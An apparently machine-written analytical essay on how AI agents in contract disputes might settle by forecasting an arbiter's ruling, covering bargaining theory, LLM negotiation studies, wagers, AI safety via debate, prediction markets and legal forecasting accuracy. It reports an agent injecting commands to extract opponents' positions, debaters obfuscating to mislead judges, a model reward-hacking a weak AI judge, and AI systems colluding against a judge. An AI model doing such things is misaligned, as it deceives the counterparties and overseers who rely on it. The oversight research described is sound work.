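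A shared prediction has the same weakness, because it cannot include facts that one side hides. Two agents that run the same model on the same contract and sample of records will agree on 60 percent, or 6,000 dollars. A seller with a good audit knows this is too high and will prefer a hearing, which costs it 5,200 dollars on average even at the original, higher costs. A seller with a bad audit will gladly pay. If the prediction is a default that either side may object to, sellers with good audits will object and the rest will underpay.

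Sellers with good audits have a reason to disclose them. If the buyer can verify the audit, showing it lowers the prediction to 40 percent, and the buyer can then take silence as a sign of a bad result. But the buyer has to know that the seller ran an audit, and be sure that the seller didn't run five and show the best one.

### The limit on voluntary deals

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a broader limit on bargaining. In their model, a seller knows the lowest price it would accept for a good, and a buyer knows the highest price it would pay. Neither knows the other's figure, and the possible figures overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade if both sides take part voluntarily and no outsider adds money. The result covers haggling,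 sealed offers, and a computer program that takes confidential reports from both sides.

Getting both sides to report honestly requires a subsidy. A buyer will report the most it would truly pay if its report cannot raise the price it pays, which suggests charging it the seller's minimum. By the same reasoning, the seller should receive the buyer's maximum. If the seller would accept 30 dollars and the buyer would pay 50, the buyer pays 30, the seller receives 50, and someone else has to supply the missing 20. Without that subsidy, the buyer understates its maximum, the seller overstates its minimum, and some trades that would benefit both fail.

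The share of worthwhile trades that fail depends on the case. If each side's figure is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 dollars, the best possible scheme completes a trade only when the buyer's figure is at least 25 dollars above the seller's. About 44 percent of worthwhile trades then fail, but they account for only about 16 percent of the possible gain because they are the trades with the smallest gains.

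Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule out settlement by prediction. It doesn't apply to two agents that share a forecast, because they can be sure that a deal is worthwhile even if they keep their hearing costs secret. It becomes relevant when one side might prefer a hearing, for example to get a public ruling. Hidden facts about the merits, like the audit, are a different problem. They change what the claim is worth to both sides, whereas the theorem assumes that the value each side puts on the claim depends only on what that side knows.

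### Promises and indivisible stakes

Fearon (1995), a political scientist, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states fight when fighting damages both. A war in his model is much like a lawsuit: each side has some chance of winning and suffers losses either way, so there are always terms that both would prefer to fighting. One of his explanations for why states miss those terms is that they have private information and are tempted to bluff about it. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal, but one would later have a reason to break it and nobody could stop that side from doing so. A declining state may attack a rising one now because it can't trust its rival to keep today's promises after growing stronger.

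Similar shifts can happen in a contract dispute. Suppose the seller automatically deletes its server logs after 30 days, and without the logs the buyer's chance of winning falls from 60 percent to 20. The seller proposes to negotiate next month and promises to treat the claim as if the logs still existed. By then a hearing will be worth 1,200 dollars to the buyer instead of 5,200, and the seller will have little reason to keep its promise. The buyer should go to the arbiter today unless the seller hands over a copy of the logs.

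Unlike the states Fearon describes, two agents with an arbiter have an authority above them. If the arbiter will enforce a settlement as readily as a ruling, most commitment problems between agents should disappear. The exceptions will be disputes where the arbiter has no control over the money, or where the settlement depends on future work that is hard to check, such as relabelling the data over six months.

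Software could also cause the opposite problem by making it too easy for agents to commit to a position. With a settlement range of 5,200 to 7,200 dollars, a buyer might lock its agent into refusing anything below 7,000 and prove to the seller that nobody can override the instruction. The seller should then pay 7,000. But if the seller has already locked its own agent into paying no more than 5,500, the dispute goes to the arbiter even though both companies would rather settle.

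A biased forecast can commit an agent to a position, just as a locked instruction can. Landeo describes work by Farmer and Pecorino (2002), who added self-serving bias to Bebchuk's model. They found that bias acts as a commitment device for the side that receives an offer, and that it makes negotiations more likely to fail. A company might therefore prefer a somewhat overconfident agent, because opponents will learn that it rejects low offers. Better forecasting would not remove this bias if the company wants to keep it.

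Fearon's remaining explanation is that some things cannot be divided. For example, the dataset seller either stops selling the data to the buyer's competitor or doesn't. He thought this seldom explained a war, because the sides can usually add a payment, link the issue to another one, or draw lots. Agents could do any of these. If the buyer has a 60 percent chance of getting the order it wants, a verifiable lottery with the same odds would save both sides the cost of a hearing.

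Public vindication is harder to replace, but it rarely seems to matter in disputes about money. Gross and Syverud interviewed 735 attorneys about cases that had gone to trial, and only three mentioned a desire for vindication (cited in Kiser et al.). Setting a precedent may be a more common motive. A marketplace that has sold the same dataset to 500 buyers could reasonably spend more than 10,000 dollars to establish that its listing was accurate.

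### How language models bargain

Research on language-model negotiators has mostly studied trades, where there is no ruling to predict, but it does show how readily the models make deals. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer.

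Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, reached more deals, but in the tenancy and job negotiations they got less from those deals than colder agents did. Agents with more dominant instructions got more from the deals they made. The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation and reached agreement 81 percent of the time, among the highest rates in the competition. Another agent got the most for itself by slipping in commands that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, which suggests that information held by a language model may not stay private for long.

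*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in a trading game. In groups of three, 216 people traded coloured chips, and each player privately valued the colours differently. Separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and Bayesian agents then played from the same starting positions. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game. They updated their estimates of the other players' values after every acceptance or refusal and proposed whatever trade had the highest expected gain.

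The Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved between 54 and 69 percent, and Gemini between 42 and 45. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one and sometimes at a loss, and the other models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

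Bebchuk's argument predicts these refusals. The Bayesian agents had no self-serving bias and calculated well, but they still made demands that others often rejected, because an aggressive demand can be the best choice when the other side's position is unknown. Language models may well send more disputes to the arbiter if they become better strategists.

The language models' generosity is weaker evidence about the future. Both studies used models from 2024, which are several generations old by December 2026. Qian and colleagues also kept each kind of player separate, so their study doesn't show what happens when a generous model meets a hard bargainer. A claimant's agent that concedes easily would keep disputes away from the arbiter to its principal's disadvantage, and the principal could instruct it to be tougher. Qian and colleagues cite work by Imas and others in which agents following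 human-written prompts produced more varied results than people negotiating for themselves, so the underlying model's default behavior may matter less than principals' instructions.

Nobody appears to have published the most important test here, which would assign language models to opposite sides of the same case file and compare their predictions of the ruling. There is reason to expect some bias, because the models have learned from a great deal of text in which advocates argue for their clients, and an instruction to represent one side could lead them to do the same. On the other hand, a model has no money at stake. Researchers could run the experiment cheaply by telling some copies that they represent the motorcyclist, telling others that they represent the driver, and giving the rest no side.

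Even a small bias could prevent a settlement if hearings are cheap. The students' guesses differed by roughly 15 to 22 percent of the sum claimed. With a 200-dollar hearing, a gap a tenth as large could keep the dataset dispute from settling.

The accident experiments also suggest a remedy, which is for an agent to give its file to a fresh copy of its model without saying which side it represents, and use the copy's forecast. A law firm would struggle to do the same, because it would need a colleague who could study a client's file without learning who the client was. Using a fresh copy should remove any bias from knowing one's side, but it won't help if the buyer's file contains only the documents the buyer chose to keep.

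## How can two opposed agents agree on one prediction?

An impartial forecaster working from one file would produce a single prediction, but someone has to pay for it, and each agent still has reasons to hide evidence and exaggerate its chances. The agents could buy an outside forecast, bet against each other on the ruling, accept penalties for inaccurate forecasts, or let outsiders trade on the result.

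### Buying a forecast

Gans models a firm that sells a perfect prediction of the trial. Whoever buys it can keep it secret or show it to the other side, which can check that it is genuine. In the dataset dispute, a purchase by the claimant would inform both sides. If the claimant learns that it would win, it discloses the prediction. Both sides then expect a full refund, and an even split of the saved hearing costs gives a settlement of 10,200 dollars. If the claimant learns that it would lose, it stays silent. The respondent knows about the purchase, infers from the silence that the claimant would lose, and refuses to pay anything. The claimant then drops the claim, since a hearing would cost it 800 dollars and win it nothing.

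Agents that already agree on the odds have little use for a forecast. If both put the claimant's chance at 60 percent, they settle at 6,200 dollars without one. With a forecast, the claimant would get 10,200 dollars 60 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 6,120. The forecast would save the respondent 80 dollars on average, so the respondent would pay up to that much for it and the claimant would pay nothing. But even the respondent does better to settle first and share the saved fee. Gans concludes that nobody would buy a forecast for a single case like this and expects forecasting firms to sell subscriptions instead.

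Agents that disagree about their chances will pay for a forecast. Take again the case in which the claimant puts its chance of winning at 75 percent, the respondent puts it at 50, and they can't settle. The claimant expects to gain 6,700 dollars from a hearing. With a forecast, it expects a 75 percent chance of 10,200 dollars, which is worth 7,650, so it would pay up to 950 for the forecast. The respondent expects to lose 6,200 dollars with a hearing and 5,100 with a forecast, so it would pay up to 1,100.

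Some of these purchases would be wasteful. If the estimates were 70 and 60 percent, the agents could settle without a forecast. The claimant would still pay up to 440 dollars for one, and the respondent up to 580, because each expects a forecast to improve its own settlement.

Each side would also rather let the other one pay. Gans avoids this by having the firm set a price that only one side will accept, which in the dataset dispute means a price between 950 and 1,100 dollars. To make sure the firm prefers such a price, he assumes that the larger of the two values is more than twice the smaller. Here 1,100 is less than twice 950, so the firm might choose a price that either side would pay, and each may then wait for the other to buy. Suppose the price is 900 dollars and each agent buys at random, with the probability that leaves its opponent indifferent between buying and waiting. About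 78 percent of the time, neither buys, and they end up at a hearing that both would have paid to avoid. At a price of 100 dollars this happens only about 1 percent of the time, so waiting is a much smaller problem for forecasts that cost a few cents to compute.

The cost rule affects who buys. When the loser pays both sides' costs, the forecast is worth 1,250 dollars to the claimant and 500 to the respondent under Gans's formulas, so his condition holds and the claimant would buy. This example contradicts his claim that the loser-pays rule lowers the highest price the firm can charge when the sides wouldn't otherwise settle. The rule lowers the total that both sides would pay, from 2,050 dollars to 1,750, but raises what the claimant alone would pay.

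Gans leaves open whether the two sides might buy the forecast together. Sharing the cost seems the natural remedy for waiting, and it also deals with selective disclosure, where an agent that buys alone could phrase the question twenty ways and show only the most favorable answer. If they buy together, the two sides can agree on one question and one file in advance, then see the answer at the same time.

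They should also agree in advance to settle on the forecaster's figure, because no real forecaster is perfect and its forecast may leave them too far apart. Suppose the forecaster picks the right winner 80 percent of the time. If it predicts a win for the claimant, Bayes' rule raises the claimant's estimate of its own chance of winning from 75 to 92 percent and the respondent's estimate of that chance from 50 to 80 percent, which is close enough to settle. If it predicts a loss, their estimates fall to 43 and 20 percent. That gap is 23 points, and they can settle only if it is 20 or less.

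### Betting on the ruling

Agents that don't trust any outside forecaster could bet against each other. *Of arguments and wagers* (Christiano, 2020), a post written in 2014, describes a scheme in which Alice and Bob disagree about something and both care what Judy will think. They bet on what Judy would conclude if she heard them out, though her conclusion may be wrong. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted a way for a person to oversee very intelligent machines without having to listen to all their arguments.

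Suppose both agents in the dataset dispute claim a 60 percent chance of winning. The arbiter offers each agent a ticket that pays 100 dollars if its side wins, and each is willing to pay 60 dollars for it. She collects 120 dollars, pays 100 to the winner and keeps 20, whichever way she rules. If her time is worth 1,000 dollars, she can offer each agent 50 tickets for 3,000 dollars. If both accept, her profit covers the time she spends on the hearing. If one refuses, it has to lower its estimate. Once the agents nearly agree on each side's chance of winning, a hearing is no longer profitable, and they have the shared prediction they need.

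The stakes have to be large because small bets don't reveal what people believe. Christiano points out that Alice would probably bet ten cents against one cent whatever she believed, if that helped to convince Judy. In the dataset dispute, shifting the odds by 10 points could change the settlement by 1,000 dollars, so an agent would be willing to lose 100 dollars on bad bets to shift them.

Even large stakes don't entirely prevent bluffing, because the bets pay out only if the arbiter hears the case. Suppose both agents really believe the claimant has a 60 percent chance of winning, but the claimant's agent offers to buy tickets at 75. The respondent's agent might take this as a sign of strong evidence and raise its own estimate to 75. The odds then match, so there is no hearing and the claimant's agent loses no money by bluffing. The same reaction is useful when the confidence is real. A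 respondent with a good private audit could show that its defence is strong by betting on it, without handing over the audit.

The scheme gives both agents a reason to investigate before they go to the arbiter. If each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, at least one of them is wrong, and the arbiter keeps the difference. Christiano suggests they could do more research, consult an expert, or pay Judy, the arbiter, for her opinion on one key issue.

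Betting on the whole case saves the arbiter's time only when the odds match. Christiano thinks betting on parts of it could save much more. Either side can make a claim, the other can offer a competing version, and they bet on which one the arbiter would find more helpful as a summary. In the dataset dispute, the agents might first bet on whether more than 5 percent of the labels are wrong, then on the error rate in one batch, and finally on a single record that the arbiter can check in seconds. For claims she never checks, she can use the odds to estimate what she would have believed if she had. She must read each claim as she would have read it at the start, so if the respondent's agent describes the errors as "within tolerance", it can't win later by explaining that the phrase has a special meaning in the trade.

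When there are many small claims, Christiano replaces dollars with attention points, each worth perhaps a minute of the judge's time. An agent that runs out can make no more claims. If there are N similar claims, he advises staking at most 1/√N of the total points on each, or a tenth for 100 claims, because otherwise luck matters too much. Points also help answer a commenter's objection that the odds would depend on which side was richer and could tolerate more risk. Christiano replied that the scheme works as long as one side will risk as much as the judge's time is worth, and that otherwise the judge can give both sides a budget of minutes. For a dispute between a large marketplace and a small firm, equal budgets seem clearly better than dollars.

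Christiano admits that he left many details open. Before she hears an argument, the judge has to know roughly how long it will take, and he suggests several ways to estimate this without choosing one. The same commenter worried that two AI systems might cooperate to mislead the judge, and Christiano agreed that the scheme needs at least one side to argue for the truth. Such cooperation is less of a problem when two agents are fighting over the same $10,000.

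### Debating in front of the arbiter

If the odds don't match, the arbiter still has to hear the argument, and she may understand the subject less well than the agents do. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for this situation. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debate produces a winner rather than a probability, unlike the wagers. But the paper also suggests training a model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates, which is close to settling on a predicted ruling.

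Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. Suppose the dataset has 80,000 records, and the claimant's agent says 9,000 labels are wrong while the respondent's agent says 3,000. Each gives a count for each half of the data. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so they split that half and repeat the process. After 17 rounds they disagree about a single record, which the arbiter checks. Irving and colleagues use a similar procedure for counting prime numbers. In their idealised mathematical model, debate lets a judge with limited time decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Without debate, such a judge can decide only problems whose solutions are quick to check.

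The halving procedure is too harsh for a real dispute, though. An agent that had honestly misjudged one label in 80,000 could lose the whole dispute if its opponent steered the debate to that record. Having the agents give odds on each claim would penalize such a mistake less.

Breaking an argument into parts can also help a dishonest agent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent can't find the false one, even though both know there must be one. The paper's remedy is close to Christiano's wagers. A prover makes the subclaims, and an estimator puts a probability on each. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins. A respondent's agent that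 defended its labels with forty obscure statistical tests would therefore gain nothing if the claimant's agent gave all forty a low probability and the respondent's agent couldn't show which of those probabilities was wrong. Some correct arguments lose too, because an honest prover is only sure to win if small changes in the probabilities don't overturn its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of this condition after finding an error in their main theorem.

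Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In the original paper, a weak image classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and having two debating agents choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific topics. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. Since each question had only two possible answers, 57.6 percent is not much better than guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reported more favourable results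 for AI judges. After a debate, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people judged claims about COVID-19 correctly 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for humans.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this variation. In the study, weaker AI judges saw a stronger model's answer to a coding or logic problem, along with criticism from another copy of that model. The criticism helped in three of five pairings of models. In these, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In one of the other two, the judge checked at least 67 percent of its correct verdicts for itself when there was no critic, but at most 31 percent when there was one. Letting the debaters respond to each other made almost no difference to the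 verdicts. This is a good reason for an arbiter who wants short hearings to allow each side one statement, at least where she can check the claims herself.

Training can make debaters better at exploiting a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as its reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but only after they limited its criticisms to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing very long criticisms. An arbiter of disputes between AI agents should probably set a word limit too.

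An agent can't choose which side of a dispute it represents. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. If this carries over to contract disputes, the agent with the weaker case will tend to argue it less persuasively, which would help the arbiter.

### Penalties for inaccurate forecasts

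An agent could bluff without penalty in Christiano's scheme because there was no hearing when the odds matched. Random referral changes this, because any forecast might be tested against a real ruling. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small trial of the idea, in which forecasters predicted what a researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about various historical claims, and she evaluated a random subset of them. Abramowicz similarly suggested retrying a random share of judges' cases, which would give the judges an incentive to rule as an appeal panel would.

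Those forecasters had no stake in Van Nostrand's conclusions, whereas the agents in a dispute want the forecast to favour them. The following made-up rule illustrates the problem. Each agent privately reports the claimant's chance of winning, and a lottery sends the case to the arbiter with probability q. If the case isn't picked, the respondent pays J times the average of the two reports. If it is, the arbiter's ruling decides the claim, and each agent also pays a penalty of S times the squared difference between its report and the outcome (1 if the claimant wins, 0 if it loses).

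A squared penalty encourages honesty when nothing else is at stake. If an agent believes the chance is p and reports r, it expects a penalty of

S[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)],

which is smallest when r = p. But the report also affects the settlement. If the claimant's agent raises its report by d, it gains Jd/2 when the case settles and expects to lose an extra Sd² when the case is heard. It therefore chooses d to maximise (1 − q)Jd/2 − qSd², which gives

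d = (1 − q)J/(4qS).

The respondent's agent lowers its report by the same amount, for the same reason.

With J at 10,000 dollars, q at 0.2 and S at 50,000, each agent skews its report by 0.2. If both believe 0.6, they report 0.8 and 0.4. The average is still 0.6, so the settlement is 6,000 dollars, the same as if both had been honest. The skews cancel only if the two sides face the same penalties. If the respondent's S is 100,000 dollars, its agent skews by only 0.1 and reports 0.5, and the settlement rises to 6,500. A large marketplace that drafted the contract could exploit this by setting heavier penalties for its customers. The skews also fail to cancel when one side is very likely to win. If both agents believe 0.9, the claimant's agent can't report more than 1, while the respondent's reports 0.7, so the settlement is 8,500 dollars instead of 9,000.

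Heavier penalties or more frequent hearings would reduce the skew, but both are expensive. To keep each skew down to 0.05, S would have to be $200,000 if the arbiter heard one case in five, and almost $5 million if she heard one in a hundred.

Paying the penalties to each other would keep the money between the two sides. It wouldn't affect honesty, because neither agent can change the other's error. With reports of 0.8 and 0.4, the claimant would receive a net 16,000 dollars if it won and pay a net 24,000 if it lost. This is the same as buying 400 of Christiano's 100-dollar tickets at 60 dollars each, so the penalties amount to a bet at the average of the two reports. If the reports had matched, no money would have changed hands. But few companies would risk 24,000 dollars over a 10,000-dollar refund. Getting the forecast from someone who doesn't care how the dispute settles would be much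 cheaper, since even a small penalty for errors would then favour an honest report.

### Letting outsiders trade on the ruling

A prediction market collects forecasts from many such outsiders. Abramowicz (2003), in *Cyber Adjudication*, sketched an early version for court cases. Each trader has to put a value on a claim and be ready to trade at that value. A trader who sets the value too high or too low will lose money to someone better informed.

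Federico Ast, the founder of Kleros, made a more detailed proposal for commercial arbitration in *The Predictive Path of Justice* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). He describes a market where lawyers, retired judges and industry experts study the evidence and buy either Claimant Shares or Respondent Shares. If the case goes to an award, shares in the winning side pay one dollar and the others pay nothing. A price of 85 cents for Claimant Shares means that traders put the claimant's chance of winning at about 85 percent. Ast hopes that a neutral price will correct both sides' optimism and persuade them to settle. He doesn't expect markets to suit disputes over novel points of law or matters of principle.

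The weak point in this design is how it rewards traders when a case settles. Ast would reward them for how early and how accurately they predicted the outcome. But if the agents settle at the market price, traders are predicting their own market. If early traders push the price to 70 cents, the dataset dispute settles at 7,000 dollars, and they appear to have been right. Random referral would fix this by cancelling all trades on a case unless a lottery sent it to the arbiter, so traders could earn money only from a real ruling.

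Traders also need to see the evidence, which may be confidential. Ast would admit only accredited legal professionals who have signed non-disclosure agreements, and would record their participation on a blockchain. This is a lot of paperwork for a 10,000-dollar dispute. AI traders might make it easier to keep the evidence confidential, because the arbiter could run them on a closed system and delete them afterwards.

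Ast has a different use for AI traders. A small dispute may attract only a handful of people, which makes the price unreliable, so he suggests that experts train AI agents on their own legal reasoning and let them trade in dozens of cases at once. The expected profit from such a dispute would be too small for a retired judge to read the file, but it could be enough for an AI agent if reading the file cost a few cents. As a rough example, suppose the two agents in a dispute fund an automated market maker of the kind designed by Robin Hanson, the economist whom Ast credits with the idea of prediction markets. It always offers to trade, can lose at most 69 dollars, and starts with a price of 50 cents. A trader who knows that the claimant's true chance is 60 percent can expect to make about 2 dollars by correcting the price. If the market cancels four trades in five because of random referral,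 the expected profit falls to 40 cents.

Ast notes that AI models often reach opposite conclusions about the same legal case, and he sees this as a reason to combine them. But if most traders run on the same few models, a hundred traders may add little to the first three or four.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs raises a more basic objection to blockchain schemes like Kleros. It argues that arbitration requires independent judgment and reasons, and that a crowd which guesses the right answer has not judged the case. This is a serious problem for replacing rulings with a market price, but it matters less if the price only helps two agents settle and either can still go to the arbiter.

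The law on prediction markets is also unsettled in the United States. Stanford Law School's *Prediction Markets* explained in November 2026 that federal appeals courts disagree about whether prediction market contracts are financial products under federal oversight or sports bets that states can ban. It also warned that some traders have inside information or can influence the event they are betting on. An arbiter would have both advantages in a market on its own rulings, so any such market would need to bar it from trading. Law360's *House Dems Push To Ban Judges From Prediction Markets* reports that senior Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee have asked the federal judiciary to bar judges from these markets.

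For a single dispute over one dataset, a forecast that the two agents buy together is much simpler than a market and probably good enough. A market makes more sense for a platform with thousands of similar disputes, because the platform could afford to fund the trading and pay for the randomly chosen hearings.

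## How accurately can rulings be predicted?

If a forecast sets the default payment in the dataset dispute, the buyer gains by objecting only when the forecast is more than 8 percentage points too low, and the seller only when it is more than 12 points too high. Many studies report the accuracy of legal forecasts, but few of their figures show whether a forecast would stay within those limits.

### How to score a forecast

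The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the forecaster picks the right winner. Accuracy means little without the base rate, which is how often each outcome occurs. If respondents win 80 percent of the cases before an arbiter, a forecaster who always picks the respondent is right 80 percent of the time without reading any of the cases.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the forecaster was. Two agents who settle at the expected award need the probability itself, so the forecasts should be calibrated, meaning that claimants win about 60 percent of the disputes forecast at 60 percent. The agents would need roughly 150 rulings on disputes with that forecast to distinguish a true win rate of 60 percent from one of 68 percent.

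The Brier score takes both confidence and correctness into account. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower is better. For a forecast of 60 percent:

- if the claimant wins, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16
- if the claimant loses, the score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

Forecasts of rulings can be graded with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If claimants win 60 percent of a set of closely contested cases, a forecaster who predicts 60 percent each time will score 0.24 on average. Someone who always predicts 50 percent scores 0.25, so even a forecaster who knows the true odds does only slightly better when disputes are close. A low score may just mean that the cases were easy.

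Predictions of rulings are best compared with those of a forecaster who gives the base rate in every case. Such a forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one case from another. If agents used those forecasts to settle disputes, every buyer claiming $10,000 would get the same refund, however bad the labels were.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared language models' forecasts with the base rate, using 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market on politics, sport and other events. Six models gave a probability for each question from its text alone, without web search. On questions resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for the base rate (lower is better). The newer Claude models did no better than the older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. An agent with a full case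 file and a current model should beat these scores, but the small margin over the base rate is a good reason to ask for the same comparison in legal studies.

A model that guesses when it doesn't know something may also be badly calibrated. If the file doesn't show what error rate the seller promised, the forecast should move towards the base rate, but a model that guesses the missing figure may move it towards 0% or 100%. Li and colleagues cite work by Nel (2025), who found that leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, and that most did worse than the base rate. Agents should test their models for overconfidence on old rulings.

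Forecasts of sums need a different measure. Squaring the errors before averaging them works because the expected award, which is the figure the agents need, then gets the best score. Averaging the errors in dollars can favor a different figure. Suppose the arbiter has a 60 percent chance of awarding 10,000 dollars and otherwise awards nothing. The expected award is 6,000 dollars, but a forecast of 6,000 is off by 4,800 dollars on average, while a forecast of 10,000 is off by only 4,000. The legal studies below all test predictions of who wins, so they are little help in judging how well anyone can forecast a sum.

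### Why 80 percent accuracy may not help

Suppose a forecaster predicts the rulings in 100 disputes. In 75 of them the contract is clear, and the forecaster picks the winner 90 percent of the time. In the other 25 it does no better than chance. Its overall accuracy is 80 percent, but the agents who need its help are in those 25 disputes, because the agents in the clear ones would mostly have agreed anyway.

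The harm from this depends on the probabilities the forecaster gives. If it gives the side it picks an 80 percent chance in every dispute, its record over all 100 looks perfectly calibrated. But when it picks the claimant in a close dispute over 10,000 dollars, the agents settle at 8,000, although the expected award is 5,000. If it gives 50 percent in close disputes, the agents can settle at 5,000 and save the cost of a hearing, even though nobody can tell who would win. Agents can settle close disputes without an accurate prediction of the winner if the forecaster can identify which disputes are close.

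*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. An AI model changed the names and summarised the facts and each side's best arguments without revealing the result. GPT-4o picked the side that had won 53.9 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9 percent, and Gemini 1.5 46.4 percent, slightly worse than chance. These models date from 2024 and worked from summaries of about 665 words. Newer models would probably do better, though perhaps not by much, since even judges with the full record had disagreed.

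The models' answers matched one another 70 to 79 percent of the time, far more often than they matched the court's. Two agents that consulted different models would often have agreed, based on forecasts that contained almost no information about the ruling.

### Forecasting human rulings

Katz and colleagues (2017) correctly predicted 70.2 percent of US Supreme Court decisions. *DRAssist* (2025) describes two other early results. Both relied on information that isn't available before a ruling. A model of the European Court of Human Rights had an average accuracy of 75 percent, but it worked from the court's own judgments, which judges write after they have decided. Another model predicted 83 percent of individual US justices' votes, but it used the other eight justices' votes in the same case.

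In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much summaries drawn from judgments reveal about the outcome. They used summaries of the facts in 33,158 UK Employment Tribunal claims. They scored predictions by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance across wins, losses and other outcomes, so a model can't do well by always predicting the most common one. The best model scored 0.62, and legal experts given the same summaries scored about 0.51. A model given only 200 phrases that hint at the outcome, such as "claimant failed to", scored 0.56, also higher than the experts.

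When Watson and colleagues removed those phrases and retrained the best model, it still scored almost 0.62. They conclude that the texts contain useful information beyond the giveaways. That may be right, but the test is weak. An AI model chose the 200 phrases, and a law professor who checked a sample of its classifications agreed with only 53 percent. The remaining text also still reflects the judge's choice of which facts to record. A study of the European court found lower accuracy when it used documents from before the judgment, though Watson and colleagues point out that those documents may also have lacked relevant facts.

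Another problem is that language models may have read the judgments during training. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a study of leaked answers in tests built from court records, found no sign that models did better on decisions they could have seen, but it could not rule out memorisation.

The best recent evidence comes from *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 835,190 filings and orders, rather than judgments, from 102,721 civil cases in 12 US states. Lera and colleagues built a system that forecast at each filing whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was already on the record. A language model extracted facts from each document. The system then looked up the most similar earlier cases and how they had ended, along with the records of the judge and law firms. The researchers trained it on the earliest 80 percent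 of cases and tested it on the rest.

The forecasts were right 61 percent of the time. Across the whole sample, plaintiffs lost 44 percent of cases, won 22 percent and settled 34 percent, so always predicting a loss would have been right about 44 percent of the time. When the system gave a win or a loss more than a 90 percent chance, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time. This is good evidence that forecasters can recognise some easy cases from the file alone, but it doesn't show that a forecast of 60 percent is equally reliable. The dataset agents need a forecast in that range.

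Lera and colleagues also found that injury and similar claims were the most predictable. Business, intellectual-property and property disputes were among the least predictable, as were cases with corporate parties. More detail about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts for predictable cases but added little for the others. After allowing for the length of the case, they found that forecasts did not become more certain as a case went on. If that holds for agents, paying for a longer investigation will often leave a hard-to-predict dispute as uncertain as before.

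The agents also need to know what an arbiter would rule if they did not settle. A third of these cases settled, so nobody knows how a judge would have decided them. Plaintiffs won a third of the remaining cases, but those are not representative of all disputes.

The arbiter can be a group of voters instead of a court. On Polymarket, when users dispute how a contract should pay out, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer. One dispute, in a market with more than $200 million of trading, was over whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave 259 disputed contracts to five language models, ran each model three times and took the majority answer.

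| Model | Agreement with the final vote | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6 percent | 87.6 percent |
| Qwen Max | 89.2 percent | 96.1 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0 percent | 95.8 percent |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 percent | 64.1 percent |
| GPT-4o with search | 71.4 percent | 86.1 percent |

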